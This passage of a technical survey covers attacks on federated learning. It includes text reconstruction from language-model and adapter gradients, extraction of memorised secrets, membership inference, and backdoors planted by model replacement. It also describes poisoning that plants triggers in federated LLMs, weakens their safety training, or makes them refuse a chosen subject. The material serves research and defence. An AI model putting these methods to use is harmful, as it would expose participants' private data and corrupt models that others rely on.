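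Noise is a more serious problem for an exact test. Random errors spread the gradient over all h dimensions, so the true tokens lie near the estimated subspace but no longer exactly in it. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pass-or-fail test with a search. It adjusts a token's vector to bring it as close as possible to the subspaces of the first 15 layers jointly, then chooses the nearest token in the vocabulary. This reduces the effect of errors in individual layers. The server again only observes, though it needs the number and length of the sequences.

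The experiment used Gemma 3 4B, a decoder with 4 billion parameters, and sequences of 16 tokens. Independent noise was added to every gradient entry. The scores are ROUGE-1.

| Standard deviation of noise | Kalikman and colleagues, 1 sequence | The same, 8 sequences | *DAGER*, 1 sequence | The same, 8 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8 | 92.2 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| 0.00001 | 97.4 | 83.9 | 0 | 0 |
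| 0.0001 | 94.1 | 27.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 71.1 | 19.4 | 0 | 0 |

A defence that stops one attack may therefore fail against the next. But the attack was much less successful with eight sequences than with one, and the model's accuracy after fine-tuning hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01. That is ten times the largest amount in the attack tests, so more noise might stop this attack with little loss of accuracy. Adding noise alone doesn't provide differential privacy, which also requires a limit on each person's influence.

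Lower numerical precision had a similar but milder effect. Storing the gradients in a 16-bit format (BF16) reduced the new attack's score from 99.1 to 94.5 with four sequences, and the older attack's to zero. Yet *DAGER* reports scores above 99 on Llama models at 16-bit precision. The older attack's zero score may therefore be partly due to the thresholds or the way the precision was lowered, not only to the number of bits.

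On EmbeddingGemma, an encoder with 300 million parameters, the attack by Kalikman and colleagues scored 60 with 16 sequences, while LAMP scored 23. Noise of 0.00001 cut their attack's score to 22. The attack also loses its signal as the number of tokens approaches the hidden width.

*AEGIS* (2026) points out that these attacks typically assume a gradient from a single mini-batch of one participant's data. Its proposed defence includes freezing the attention weights, so that participants send no gradient for them. Fine-tuning with adapters often freezes these weights anyway, to save computing and bandwidth.

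### Adapters leak too

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that participants train while the rest of the model stays fixed. In a common design, the adapter compresses each token's vector into a shorter one, called the bottleneck, applies an activation function and expands the result back to the original length. Participants send only the adapters' gradients. *DAGER* scores zero in this setting if it relies on the frozen attention layers.

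But the adapter's first layer is itself a linear layer that receives token vectors. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) attack an adapter placed directly after the embedding table. For each bottleneck neuron, the server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient, as in the single-record attack on images, and gets a mixture of the token vectors that activated the neuron. The server can then test whether each token in the vocabulary has a vector in the subspace spanned by these mixtures. It assembles the matching tokens into sentences, discards ungrammatical or implausible ones, and checks the rest against the gradient of a deeper adapter. The server only needs to observe the updates it receives.

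The attack scored at least 99 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 with batches of up to eight on BERT, GPT-2 Large and Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen, it still scored 100 on all three sets of short sentences with batches of 128. In these tests, two adapters in Qwen have about 26 million weights, or about 0.3% of the model's 7.6 billion parameters. Making the update hundreds of times smaller therefore doesn't necessarily prevent the server from reading the text.

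Against GPT-2 Large, the attack scored 100 on CoLA at every batch size, but on the two sets of film-review sentences its score fell from 100 at 32 sentences to zero at 64. Chen and colleagues' theorem states that the server can identify at most as many tokens as the bottleneck has neurons, which is 640 in GPT-2 Large and 1,792 in Qwen. This limit is a better explanation for the drop than their suggestion that GPT's one-directional attention may be responsible, because Qwen also has one-directional attention.

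The main experiments used bottlenecks half as wide as the model, which is wide for a method meant to save parameters. The attack recovered less in further tests with narrower bottlenecks. A bottleneck of 64 neurons would cap recovery at 64 different tokens, which is still enough for a few sentences. Dropping small gradient entries was a poor substitute for a narrower bottleneck, since the attack still scored about 25 after the participant set 99% of the entries to zero.

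The attack doesn't directly apply to LoRA, another popular way to train few parameters. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer uses W + AB. If A has r columns, its gradient has rank at most r, and the exact vocabulary test requires fewer than r tokens. *DAGER* scored about 95 on a Llama model with r = 256 and batches of four, after some initial training. (B normally starts at zero, so the first gradients for A carry little or no information.)

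*MineGrad* (2026) casts doubt on the conclusion that a very small r offers good protection. Its attack reconstructed text almost perfectly from LoRA gradients on BERT and RoBERTa, a related encoder, and still succeeded with r as low as 4. The rank limit of one matrix therefore restricts a particular test but does not guarantee privacy in general.

### Extracting text from the shared model

An attacker may not need to see anyone's update, because every participant receives the shared model and language models sometimes memorise unusual strings, such as phone numbers or passwords. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2026) studied a dishonest participant who uses only the successive versions of that model.

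They found that a version of the model from a round in which the victim took part can reveal more than the final model, because later training partly erases what the model memorized. To find such rounds, the attacker fine-tunes its own copies of the model, some on ordinary text and some with invented sensitive data added. The sensitive data mainly changes certain layers in the last few blocks. If a shared version shows the same pattern of changes, the attacker pushes those weights further in the same direction, which strengthens the memorization of unusual strings but hardly affects ordinary text. The attacker then prompts the model with a likely opening, such as "Your verification code is", and reads the completion.

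This attack recovered up to 63% of the sensitive strings when the attacker only observed during training, and up to 71% when the attacker also sent altered updates to strengthen the shared model's memorization of them. The attacker doesn't need the server's help in either case, but has to know the text that precedes the secret. A recovery counted as successful if the secret was among the model's three best guesses. Hiding individual updates from the server wouldn't prevent the attack, because the attacker reads the shared model.

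*Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) also extracted training data from the shared model, even with simple text generation, and extracted more by tracking how the model changed between rounds. Larger models leaked more, which supports a link between size and leakage, but through memorisation rather than the number of values in an update. A large model fine-tuned on pooled data can also memorise text, so the result doesn't show that sending more parameters exposes the participants.

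## Telling whether a record was used in training

In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether a participant trained on it. If hospitals train a model on cancer patients' records, as in an example from Zhao and colleagues, learning that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis. The attacker only has to answer a yes-or-no question about a record it has, without separating the records in a batch or searching for an unknown image. There is a simple argument that longer updates leak more about membership.

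### Why extra dimensions help

Suppose a participant averages the gradients of B records, each of length 1:

u = (1/B) · Σ g_i

The attacker has the shared model, so it can compute the gradient g that the target record would produce. It then takes the inner product u · g, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the participant used the record, one of the g_i equals g and contributes 1/B. The other records contribute only chance agreement. Two unrelated directions have an inner product of about 1/√d, positive or negative, and B such terms add up to about √B/√d because they partly cancel. Dividing by B gives noise of about 1/√(Bd). The signal, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is therefore

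(1/B) / (1/√(Bd)) = √(d/B)

For a batch of 100 records:

| Dimension d | Signal, 1/B | Noise, 1/√(Bd) | Signal in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0032 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |

The signal stays the same size as d grows, but the noise shrinks. At d = 1,000, an attacker who accepts one false alarm per 1,000 non-members would catch about half of the members. If the attacker checked a million people of whom 100 were members, the test would flag about 1,000 non-members and 50 members, so most of the flags would be wrong. At d = 1,000,000, the test would make almost no mistakes.

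B counts every record that contributes to the numbers the attacker sees. If the attacker sees only the average over K equal participants, the signal falls to √(d/(KB)), so averaging over four participants halves it. In this model, only the other records' gradients protect the target. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* analyzes such tests on ordinary gradient training more formally and concludes that this training already provides some basic membership privacy.

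### People in published genetic averages

Geneticists had the same problem with averaged DNA data. Studies of a disease used to publish how common a variant was among the patients at each of many positions in the genome. With 100 patients and a variant that makes up 30% of the copies in the general population, one patient who carries two copies raises the group's expected frequency from 0.300 to 0.307. Chance alone moves that frequency by about 0.032, so a single position gives almost no evidence of who took part. But the small shifts add up over thousands of positions, and the total again grows with the square root of the ratio of positions to people.

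*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) used this to detect people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture. *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool* (Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues, 2009) analysed the power of such tests in order to advise researchers on how many positions they could safely publish. The US National Institutes of Health and other bodies restricted public access to summary data in response, according to the abstract of a 2012 talk with the same title.

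By 2015 computer scientists had shown that the test still works when the published frequencies are considerably distorted, and that the attacker needs only one outsider's genome for comparison instead of a large reference sample. In simulations with 100 people, independent positions and frequencies rounded down to a multiple of 0.1, detection improved as the number of positions rose from 200 to 10,000. In real genomes, neighbouring positions tend to be inherited together, so 10,000 of them carry less information than 10,000 independent ones. The same problem affects gradients, probably more severely.

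### Testing a participant's update

Li, Li and Ribeiro (2023), in *Effective Passive Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning Against Overparameterized Models*, applied membership inference to federated learning. Their attacker only watches the messages between the server and one participant, and needs no examples of the participant's data. They observed that when a large image classifier's parameters are close to values that perform well on new images, the gradients of different images behave like independent random directions.

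One version of their attack measures the cosine between the target's gradient and the update, and infers membership if it is well above zero. The other subtracts the target's gradient from the update and checks whether the result is shorter. Suppose the update is the sum of (3, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), which is (3, 4, 0), with a squared length of 25. Subtracting the first gradient leaves (0, 4, 0) and lowers the squared length to 16. Subtracting an outsider's gradient, say (0, 0, 2), leaves (3, 4, −2) and raises it to 29. Both versions rest on the same inner product, since

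‖S‖² − ‖S − a‖² = 2 S·a − ‖a‖²

and the left side is positive exactly when S·a is more than half of ‖a‖². The second version therefore comes with a ready-made threshold, halfway between what a member and a non-member should produce. In practice the attacker also has to scale the target's gradient to match the learning rate and the number of records.

Li and colleagues report that many defences barely affect these attacks, and that the attacks work better on more overparameterized networks of the same architecture. The second finding fits the √(d/B) formula, but it doesn't prove that geometry is the reason, because a network with more parameters can also memorise more.

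Real gradients depart from the formula in several ways, most importantly because their variation is concentrated in some directions. The noise therefore depends on the effective dimension rather than on d. In the earlier example of a model with a million parameters and an effective dimension of 121, the signal for 100 records would be 1.1 standard deviations, not 100. An attacker who knew the variance in every direction could recover much of the lost signal by giving less weight to high-variance directions. But the attacker would have to estimate those variances, and small errors in the low-variance directions would then have a large effect on the result.

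The gradients of different records partly align, so the gradient of a record that wasn't used in training also has a positive inner product with the update. The attacker therefore has to work out how large an inner product to expect from such a record. It is unsettled how strongly gradients align in trained networks. Li and colleagues found them nearly perpendicular, whereas Guo and colleagues attributed their poor reconstructions from trained networks to the gradients of different images becoming more alike.

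The gradients also differ in length. Once the model fits a record well, that record's gradient is close to zero and adds little to the update. If it is a tenth as long as the others, the signal is a tenth as strong. Local training weakens the signal further, because the later gradients differ from the one the attacker computes and B, the number of records contributing to the update, grows to include all those used in the round. With 10,000 records, even a million independent dimensions would give a signal of only 10 standard deviations.

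### Watching the model learn, and provoking it

An earlier attack, described in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018), uses the size of a record's gradient. Training pushes the gradient of each training record towards zero but doesn't do this for records the model has never seen, so a record with an unusually small gradient is more likely to have been used in training.

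The attacker computes the target record's gradient and error, along with the model's outputs for that record, at five points during training. It feeds these to a neural network that estimates the probability that the record was used in training. To train that network, the attacker needs some records it knows were in the training data and some it knows were not. In the federated experiments, it knew half of each participant's training records, which is a strong assumption.

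An attacker can also provoke the model. It raises the error on the target record by moving the parameters along the gradient instead of against it:

W ← W + γ · ∂L/∂W

where γ sets the size of the push. If some participant holds the record, that participant's next round of training will bring the error down again abruptly. If nobody does, the error stays high or changes slowly. The attacker repeats the push in each round, and the two cases drift further apart. A dishonest participant can do this as well as the server. The server has one more option, which is to stop sending a participant the shared model and return only that participant's own parameters, so that the model memorises the participant's data without dilution by the others.

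The experiments used four participants, and the attacker's test set held equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would score 50%.

| Data and network | Server observes | Server raises error | Server isolates and raises error | Participant observes | Participant raises error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, AlexNet | 85.1% | 88.2% | 92.1% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100 images, DenseNet | 79.2% | 82.1% | 87.3% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
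| Texas hospital records, fully connected | 66.4% | 69.5% | 71.7% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Shopping records, fully connected | 72.4% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 69.8% |

Averaging protects people, as the formula predicts. On AlexNet, an observing participant's accuracy fell from 89% with two participants to 67% with five. Timing mattered as much. A server that observed five of the first 25 passes through the data reached 57%, barely better than guessing, but one that observed between the 100th and 300th pass reached 85%.

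In *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning*, Zari, Xu and Neglia (2021) repeated this setup and found that the model was heavily overfitted, with 99% accuracy on the training images and 36% on new ones. They suggest that a real server would have stopped training earlier. Their own attack ignores the gradients and records only the probability the model assigns to the correct label in each round. This probability rises differently during training for records that were used in training than for those that were not.

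With five such numbers per record, Zari and colleagues reached 89.5% on AlexNet and 84.2% on DenseNet, better than the attack that used the gradients. On the shopping records they did worse, with 60.1% against 72.4% for the gradient attack. For AlexNet, their attack model took up about 1 megabyte, compared with 1,053 for the gradient attack, and its input doesn't get longer as the target model grows. At least on these images, the attacker gained nothing from seeing millions of gradient values. The attack identified members by how the model's predictions changed, so a participant that shared predictions instead of parameters could also leak some of this information.

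### Newer attacks and stricter scoring

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, divide attacks into those that analyse the updates and those that track how the model's outputs change over training. They note that an insider in federated learning sees many successive versions of the model, whereas an outsider attacking a finished product usually sees one. Chang, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning*, also track change over training, by computing the slope of the model's error or output on a record across rounds. They intend this as a way to audit how much a federated system leaks with little computation.

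*FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses other participants' updates to estimate what an update looks like when its sender does not hold the target record, then tests whether the suspect's update stands out. This addresses one weakness of the simple inner-product test, which assumes that an outsider's gradient agrees with the update only by chance.

Active attacks have become harder to spot. Raising the model's error on a target record produces an unusual update, which a server might notice or filter out. The AGREvader attack mixes the hostile gradient with ordinary ones so that the total stays close to an honest update. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes AGREvader in its comparisons and proposes another attack, based on poisoning, along with a defence. *United We Defend* (2026) reports that participants who coordinate their protection can substantially weaken seven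 membership attacks on three datasets with a small loss of accuracy.

Researchers have also changed how they score attacks. An accuracy of 75% on a balanced test may mean that the attacker does moderately better than guessing for everyone, or that it is certain about some people and guessing about the rest. The second case is a more serious breach for the people it is certain about. The supplement to *FedMIA* therefore also reports the share of members the attacker identifies while keeping false alarms very rare, which focuses on the most exposed records. Keeping false alarms rare also matters when members are a small part of the population, as in the example of a million people above.

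Even by this measure, older results may be too pessimistic about privacy. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) re-examined LiRA, which many researchers consider the strongest attack on finished models. LiRA trains many copies of a model, some with the target record and some without, and checks which group the real model's output resembles more. Jebreel and colleagues say that earlier tests often overstated its success because the models under attack were overconfident about their training data. Zari and colleagues raised the same objection to the 2018 federated experiments.

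### Whether larger models memorise more

If overfitting drives many of these attacks, the number of parameters may matter because it affects what the model memorises, regardless of how long the update is. Nasr and colleagues compared two fully trained image classifiers whose accuracy dropped by similar amounts on new images. Their attack scored 74.3% on a DenseNet with 25.6 million parameters and 64.3% on a ResNet with 1.7 million. But the DenseNet classified all of its training images correctly and the ResNet only 89%, so size wasn't the only difference.

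Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, prove a link for linear regression between the number of parameters and how well an attacker can tell whether a record was used in training. Each of n training records has D features, all independent standard normal numbers, and a label equal to a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ². The model uses p of the D features, with one parameter for each. If p is larger than n, many choices of parameters fit every training label exactly, including the noise, and training picks the one with the smallest norm. The attacker sees a record's features and the model's prediction, but not the true label or the parameters.

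As n, p and D grow in proportion, the prediction follows a normal distribution around zero whether or not the model trained on the record. Only the variance differs. For a typical record, and with D much larger than p, the variances are approximately

- member: σ₁² = 1 + σ²
- non-member: σ₀² = (1 + σ²) · n/(p − n)

A member's prediction simply reproduces its label, so its spread doesn't depend on p. For a new record, the prediction shrinks towards zero as p grows. When p is more than 2n, the attacker's best strategy is to guess "member" if the prediction lies further from zero than α, the point where the two bell curves cross. Tan and colleagues measure success by the membership advantage, the share of members the attacker catches minus the share of non-members it wrongly accuses:

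advantage = 2 · [Φ(α/σ₀) − Φ(α/σ₁)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Between n and 2n parameters the advantage falls, and at 2n it is zero because the variances are equal. After that it rises towards 1. With 1,000 records and σ = 1, it is about 0.5 at 11,000 parameters and 0.8 at 101,000.

The ratio of the two standard deviations is √(p/n − 1). For large p, this has nearly the same form as √(d/B), the square root of parameters over records. This attacker never sees an update, however. More parameters help it because the model's behavior then differs more between training records and new records. Tan and colleagues found the same rise in simulations of three other models, including one with random ReLU features.

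The theorem depends on the attacker not knowing the label. Every model with p > n fits its training labels exactly, so an attacker who has the label can identify training records perfectly by checking whether the error is zero. Once p exceeds n, adding parameters makes no difference to this attack, which works as well at 1,100 parameters as at 101,000.

### Regularization changes the comparison

A year later, a largely overlapping group reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (Tan, LeJeune and colleagues, 2023). They varied the width of networks that classify shopping records, classify images and translate sentences. When they trained each network until it did best on held-out data, the wider ones were more accurate and leaked more, in line with the theorem. They then equalized leakage by stopping each network's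 training when an attacker reached a given advantage. The wider networks made fewer errors at equal leakage, and leaked less at equal accuracy.

Their explanation is that wide networks learn the general pattern even faster than they memorise individual records. If training stops early enough, a wide network has learned most of what is useful and little about any one person. Stopping early is a form of regularization, which is any measure that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. If training continues past that point, the attacker's advantage can keep rising even after accuracy on new data has levelled off.

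The two papers' results seem to conflict most on ridge regularization, which adds a penalty λ on large parameters. A stronger penalty increased leakage in the 2022 paper's linear regression, while in the 2023 paper's logistic regression, a larger model with a suitable penalty was more private than a smaller one with the same accuracy.

The results differ partly because the papers assume different attackers. The attacker in the 2022 paper doesn't know the label and only judges how far the prediction is from zero. The penalty shrinks predictions for non-members more than for members, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. With p/n = 11, the formulas give a ratio between the two groups' prediction variances of 10 without a penalty and 12 with an extremely strong one, which raises the attacker's advantage only from 0.50 to about 0.54. The attacker in the 2023 paper knows the label and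 looks for records that the model fits suspiciously well. A stronger penalty weakens this attack because it keeps the model from fitting its training labels so closely.

The 2022 and 2023 models also assume different data. In the 2022 regression model, all features are equally informative, so a small model misses part of the pattern. The 2023 model has a few informative features and many weak, irrelevant ones, which a large model can use to fit noise without worsening its predictions for new records.

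The papers agree that larger models leak more when the regularization penalty λ is fixed. The 2023 paper proves that for any fixed λ, an attacker using a single threshold on the error approaches an advantage of 1 as the number of parameters per record goes to infinity. Larger models leak less only when the regularization grows along with the model. Someone who enlarges a model without changing the other settings should therefore expect more leakage, though retuning the training for privacy may reduce it. Tan and colleagues don't claim that this holds for every model or every kind of regularization.

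Both papers consider an attacker who queries a finished model, not a server that receives updates. Early stopping should also help against such a server to the extent that its attack relies on memorisation, since the late rounds leaked most in the federated experiments. But the inner-product test doesn't require memorisation, so it can work on the first gradient a participant sends if the batch is small compared with the effective dimension.

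## How dishonest participants corrupt a plain average

A single participant can move a weighted mean by any amount. In the earlier example with three participants, A held a tenth of the data and the current parameters were (1.0, 2.0). Suppose A wants the next model to be (5.0, 5.0). B and C together contribute (0.6, 2.1) to the mean, so A has to contribute the remaining (4.4, 2.9). Its weight is 0.1, so it sends (44, 29). The server then computes 0.1 × 44 + 0.6 = 5.0 and 0.1 × 29 + 2.1 = 5.0.

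A normally doesn't know what B and C will send, but it knows the current model w_t and can guess that they will stay close to it. If X is the model A wants and p is A's weight in the mean, A sends

w_t + (X − w_t)/p

which here is (41, 32). The new model is (4.7, 5.3). It misses the target by (−0.3, +0.3), the weighted sum of B's and C's own changes, and this error usually shrinks late in training as honest changes get smaller or cancel out.

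A multiplies every change it wants by 1/p, regardless of the number of parameters. This factor is 10 here and would be 5,000 for one phone among 5,000 with equal weights. Model size can still affect what an attacker does with this control and how well a defence limits it.

### False data and false updates

To send (41, 32), A has to write its update directly. A could instead corrupt its local data and train normally. In label flipping, for example, A might change each label y in a ten-class dataset to 9 − y, so that a picture of a 3 is labeled 6.

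Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues explain in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that falsifying data is a weaker attack than falsifying the update directly, because false data can only lead to updates that some data could produce. The function max(x, y) has slopes of only 0 and 1, so no example can give it a gradient of 50, but a participant that writes its own gradient can send 50. Label flipping does more harm when the attacker uses more flipped examples, which the server can't count. A cap on how much data each participant may use therefore weakens the attack.

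Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, compared corrupting the training data with writing model updates directly. They used a model that predicts the next word, with about 80,000 Reddit users as participants. Eight attackers who wrote their own updates made the model give their chosen word half the time. Doing this by only corrupting data took 400 attackers according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, according to its results section.

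### Ruining the model or replacing it

An attacker who wants the model to fail in general can train it to make larger errors and multiply the update by a very large number. One such update ruins a plain average, but the damage is obvious. Shejwalkar and colleagues worry more about a loss of a few points, because a company that reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have had 85%. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues consider backdoors harder to detect than general failures, because the server doesn't know which inputs to test.

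Bagdasaryan and colleagues plant backdoors by model replacement. The attacker starts from the shared model, w_t, and trains it on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, using a low learning rate so that the result, X, stays close to w_t. The attacker then sends w_t + γ(X − w_t), where the factor γ cancels the averaging, as in A's calculation. Their experiments used γ = 100, though smaller values also worked to some extent.

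One backdoor made an image classifier with 2.7 million parameters label cars with racing stripes as birds. Another made a word predictor with 10 million parameters complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". A single attacker in a single round made the backdoor work almost 100% of the time without lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs. Corrupting only the training data had no effect in one round.

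The backdoors then faded as honest participants continued training. Those planted in the earliest rounds disappeared quickly, but those planted after the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds tended to last. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in deployed systems than submitting backdoored updates over many rounds.

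### Why a model has room for a backdoor

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and x₃ is zero in every ordinary input. An attacker can set w₃ to 10 and use x₃ = 1 as the trigger. No ordinary prediction changes, so a test on ordinary data won't reveal the backdoor. Honest training won't remove it either, because the gradient for w₃ is the error signal times x₃, which is zero.

Large networks have many approximate versions of w₃. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute part of their attack's success to this spare capacity, since accuracy on the main task doesn't measure what else a model has learned. In their word predictor, 94% of the weights were word embeddings, and each participant changed only the embeddings of words in its own data. A backdoor that depends on rare words can therefore remain unchanged for many rounds.

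Evidence is mixed on whether more trainable parameters make backdoors easier to plant. Sun and colleagues found that a network of fixed size had more trouble learning a backdoor when it covered more people's handwriting, but they left the effect of model size open. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), in which the server is the attacker, reports that backdoors were noticeably harder to plant through LoRA adapters of rank 512 than through rank 1,024 or full fine-tuning. *PoisonForge* (2026) found the opposite outside federated learning. Its attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on average with full fine-tuning and 43.1% with LoRA, perhaps because full fine-tuning spreads the poisoned signal over more parameters.

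A backdoor with a simple trigger needs very few parameters. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) planted one-word triggers in 7-billion-parameter language models through rank-4 adapters in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. Sending fewer parameters may rule out complicated backdoors, but it didn't prevent these.

### Norm clipping

The simplest defence is to limit the length of each update. In norm clipping, the server chooses a bound M and shrinks any longer change Δ to that length:

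Δ ← Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

In the example, A wanted to move the model by (4, 3), so it sent a change of (40, 30), which has length 50. With M = 2, the server shrinks this to (1.6, 1.2). A has a tenth of the weight in the average, so it moves the model by only (0.16, 0.12), a distance of 0.2. The honest changes had lengths of 1.41, 1 and 0.5, so the server does not shrink them. In general, attackers with a combined weight p can contribute at most pM to the average in one round.

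But A can push again in the next round. At 0.2 per round, it could cover the full distance of 5 in 25 rounds if no other participant's updates counteracted it. Honest participants' updates do counteract a change that raises the error on their data, so clipping should work better against an attacker who wants general failure than against one who changes a weight like w₃.

The server also has to set the bound M high enough to accept honest updates, so if these get longer as models grow, M has to rise too. An attacker can then concentrate the larger permitted length in a few coordinates. For the larger digit network in the first section, setting M to the typical length of an honest update would let an attacker change one parameter by about 1,300 times the normal spread.

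Sun and colleagues tested clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a set bound, on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 participants per round. One attacker in every round tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but a bound of 5 stopped it only when the server also added a little random noise.

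Clipping has worked less well on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that a bound of 10 cut a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26% on CIFAR-10 images, but left three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments working 60% to 70% of the time. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) found that clipping slowed a backdoor stored in the embeddings of rare words but hardly reduced its final success rate. The attack changes so few parameters that its updates fit within a bound loose enough for honest training.

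### How many participants an attacker can control

Most experiments assume far more attackers than a large phone network is likely to have. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a review of 50 papers on defences, describes 20% malicious participants as a common benchmark. Shejwalkar and colleagues calculate that 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy and unlock phones at about $25 each, or build a hidden network of infected ones, and then keep up with changes to the training software. The researchers think someone with that much access would make more money from stealing passwords or advertising fraud.

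They estimated that, realistically, at most 0.1% of participants could contribute corrupted data and at most 0.01% could poison the model directly, which requires control of the device's software. They then tested attacks at these percentages on handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 images and shopping records, with 1,000 to 34,000 simulated participants.

The plain average did better than earlier work had suggested. With 0.01% of participants malicious, direct poisoning lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on the images and from 85.4% to 76.4% on the shopping records. For handwritten characters, the paper gives a drop of 10 points in one place and about 2 in another. With norm clipping, no attack with a realistic share of malicious participants lowered accuracy by more than 1 point. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants malicious, repeated direct poisoning lowered the clipped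 average's accuracy by less than 5 points.

The results for the plain average depend heavily on how rarely the server picked an attacker. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments, the server chose 25 or 50 participants per round for 500 or 1,000 rounds, so if 0.01% of participants were attackers, it would pick one only one to three times per run. They also scored each run by its best accuracy in any round, so a model that an attacker destroyed in round 400 would keep its earlier score. With 5,000 phones per round, the same share of attackers would put at least one in about 39% of rounds, so the case for clipping is much stronger than the case for relying on attackers being picked rarely.

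When the participants are institutions, a single dishonest member can make up a large share of the group. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider direct poisoning impractical in this setting because members have contracts and professionally maintained systems, and an attacker would risk criminal charges. This is a judgement about incentives. Their experiments on institutions tested only corrupted data, which did not harm even a plain average.

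### Attackers who don't coordinate

Large attacks are hard partly because many of them need the compromised devices to stay in contact, so they can share data and agree on a false update. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes this requirement. It describes hypothetical malware that infects many phones and then acts on each one independently, without knowing how the server combines updates.

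Each device first computes an honest update, u, and then moves it in the opposite direction by a distance μ:

false update = u − μ · u/‖u‖

If u is (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, and μ is 1.2, the device sends (−0.42, −0.56), which points the opposite way and has length 0.7. μ must be large enough to do damage but small enough to look normal. The device estimates it from the successive shared models it has received. For each parameter, it takes the median change between rounds and adds four times the typical deviation from that median. μ is the length of the resulting vector.

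This attack reduced the accuracy of a model trained by plain averaging on MNIST digits from 95% to 14% when 20% of participants were malicious. It also evaded most of the defences tested, partly because its updates stayed within the normal variation of honest ones. Several of those defences failed with only 5% of participants malicious. The strongest defence, FLTrust, compares participants' updates with one the server computes from its own small trusted dataset.

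Mouri and colleagues say their results contradict the view that plain averaging is enough for real systems. But in their tests, malicious participants made up 1% to 30% of the total, well above the 0.01% in dispute. In their simulation of a phone network, 10,000 of the 50,000 participants were malicious, and accuracy fell from 71% to 10%. The attack makes infected phones easier to use, but the attacker still has to infect them and alter their training software.

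### Poisoning federated language models

Recent experiments on language models usually involve only a few participants, so their results apply better to groups of institutions than to phones. In *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), ten participants fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters with LoRA for 20 rounds. Up to four participants were malicious. They trained on poisoned examples and multiplied their updates by only 1.2, since attackers with 40% of the weight in the average hardly need to amplify their updates.

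The table shows how often Llama 2 7B gave the attacker's intended response under plain averaging. The ranges cover five ways of building the trigger.

| Attacker's goal | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Negative answers | 0–3% | 44–92% |
| Refusing requests | 0–1% | 40–91% |
| Misclassifying sentiment | 37–51% | 67–74% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 40–47% | 43–57% |

The first two rows show clear backdoors. In the last row the trigger made little difference, so the poisoning seems to have weakened the model's safety training in general. When Chen and colleagues removed suspicious updates with their own defence, compliance without the trigger fell to 1% or less, which suggests that the malicious participants had caused that compliance. The backdoors were less reliable on the other models; on Mistral, negative answers with the trigger ranged from 7% to 38%.

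An attacker can also weaken safety training without a trigger. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024), malicious participants train on automatically generated examples of unsafe behaviour. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B became clearly less safe when 20% of participants were malicious. The 2024 paper reports that the server can hardly tell malicious updates from honest ones, but *Safe-FedLLM* found that the two kinds form separate groups in the adapter's parameters.

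The opposite attack makes a model too cautious. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious participants trained on refusals about one subject, such as lawyers or a political party, and the shared model learned to refuse requests about it. Each participant had 500 examples, and up to 20% of participants were malicious.

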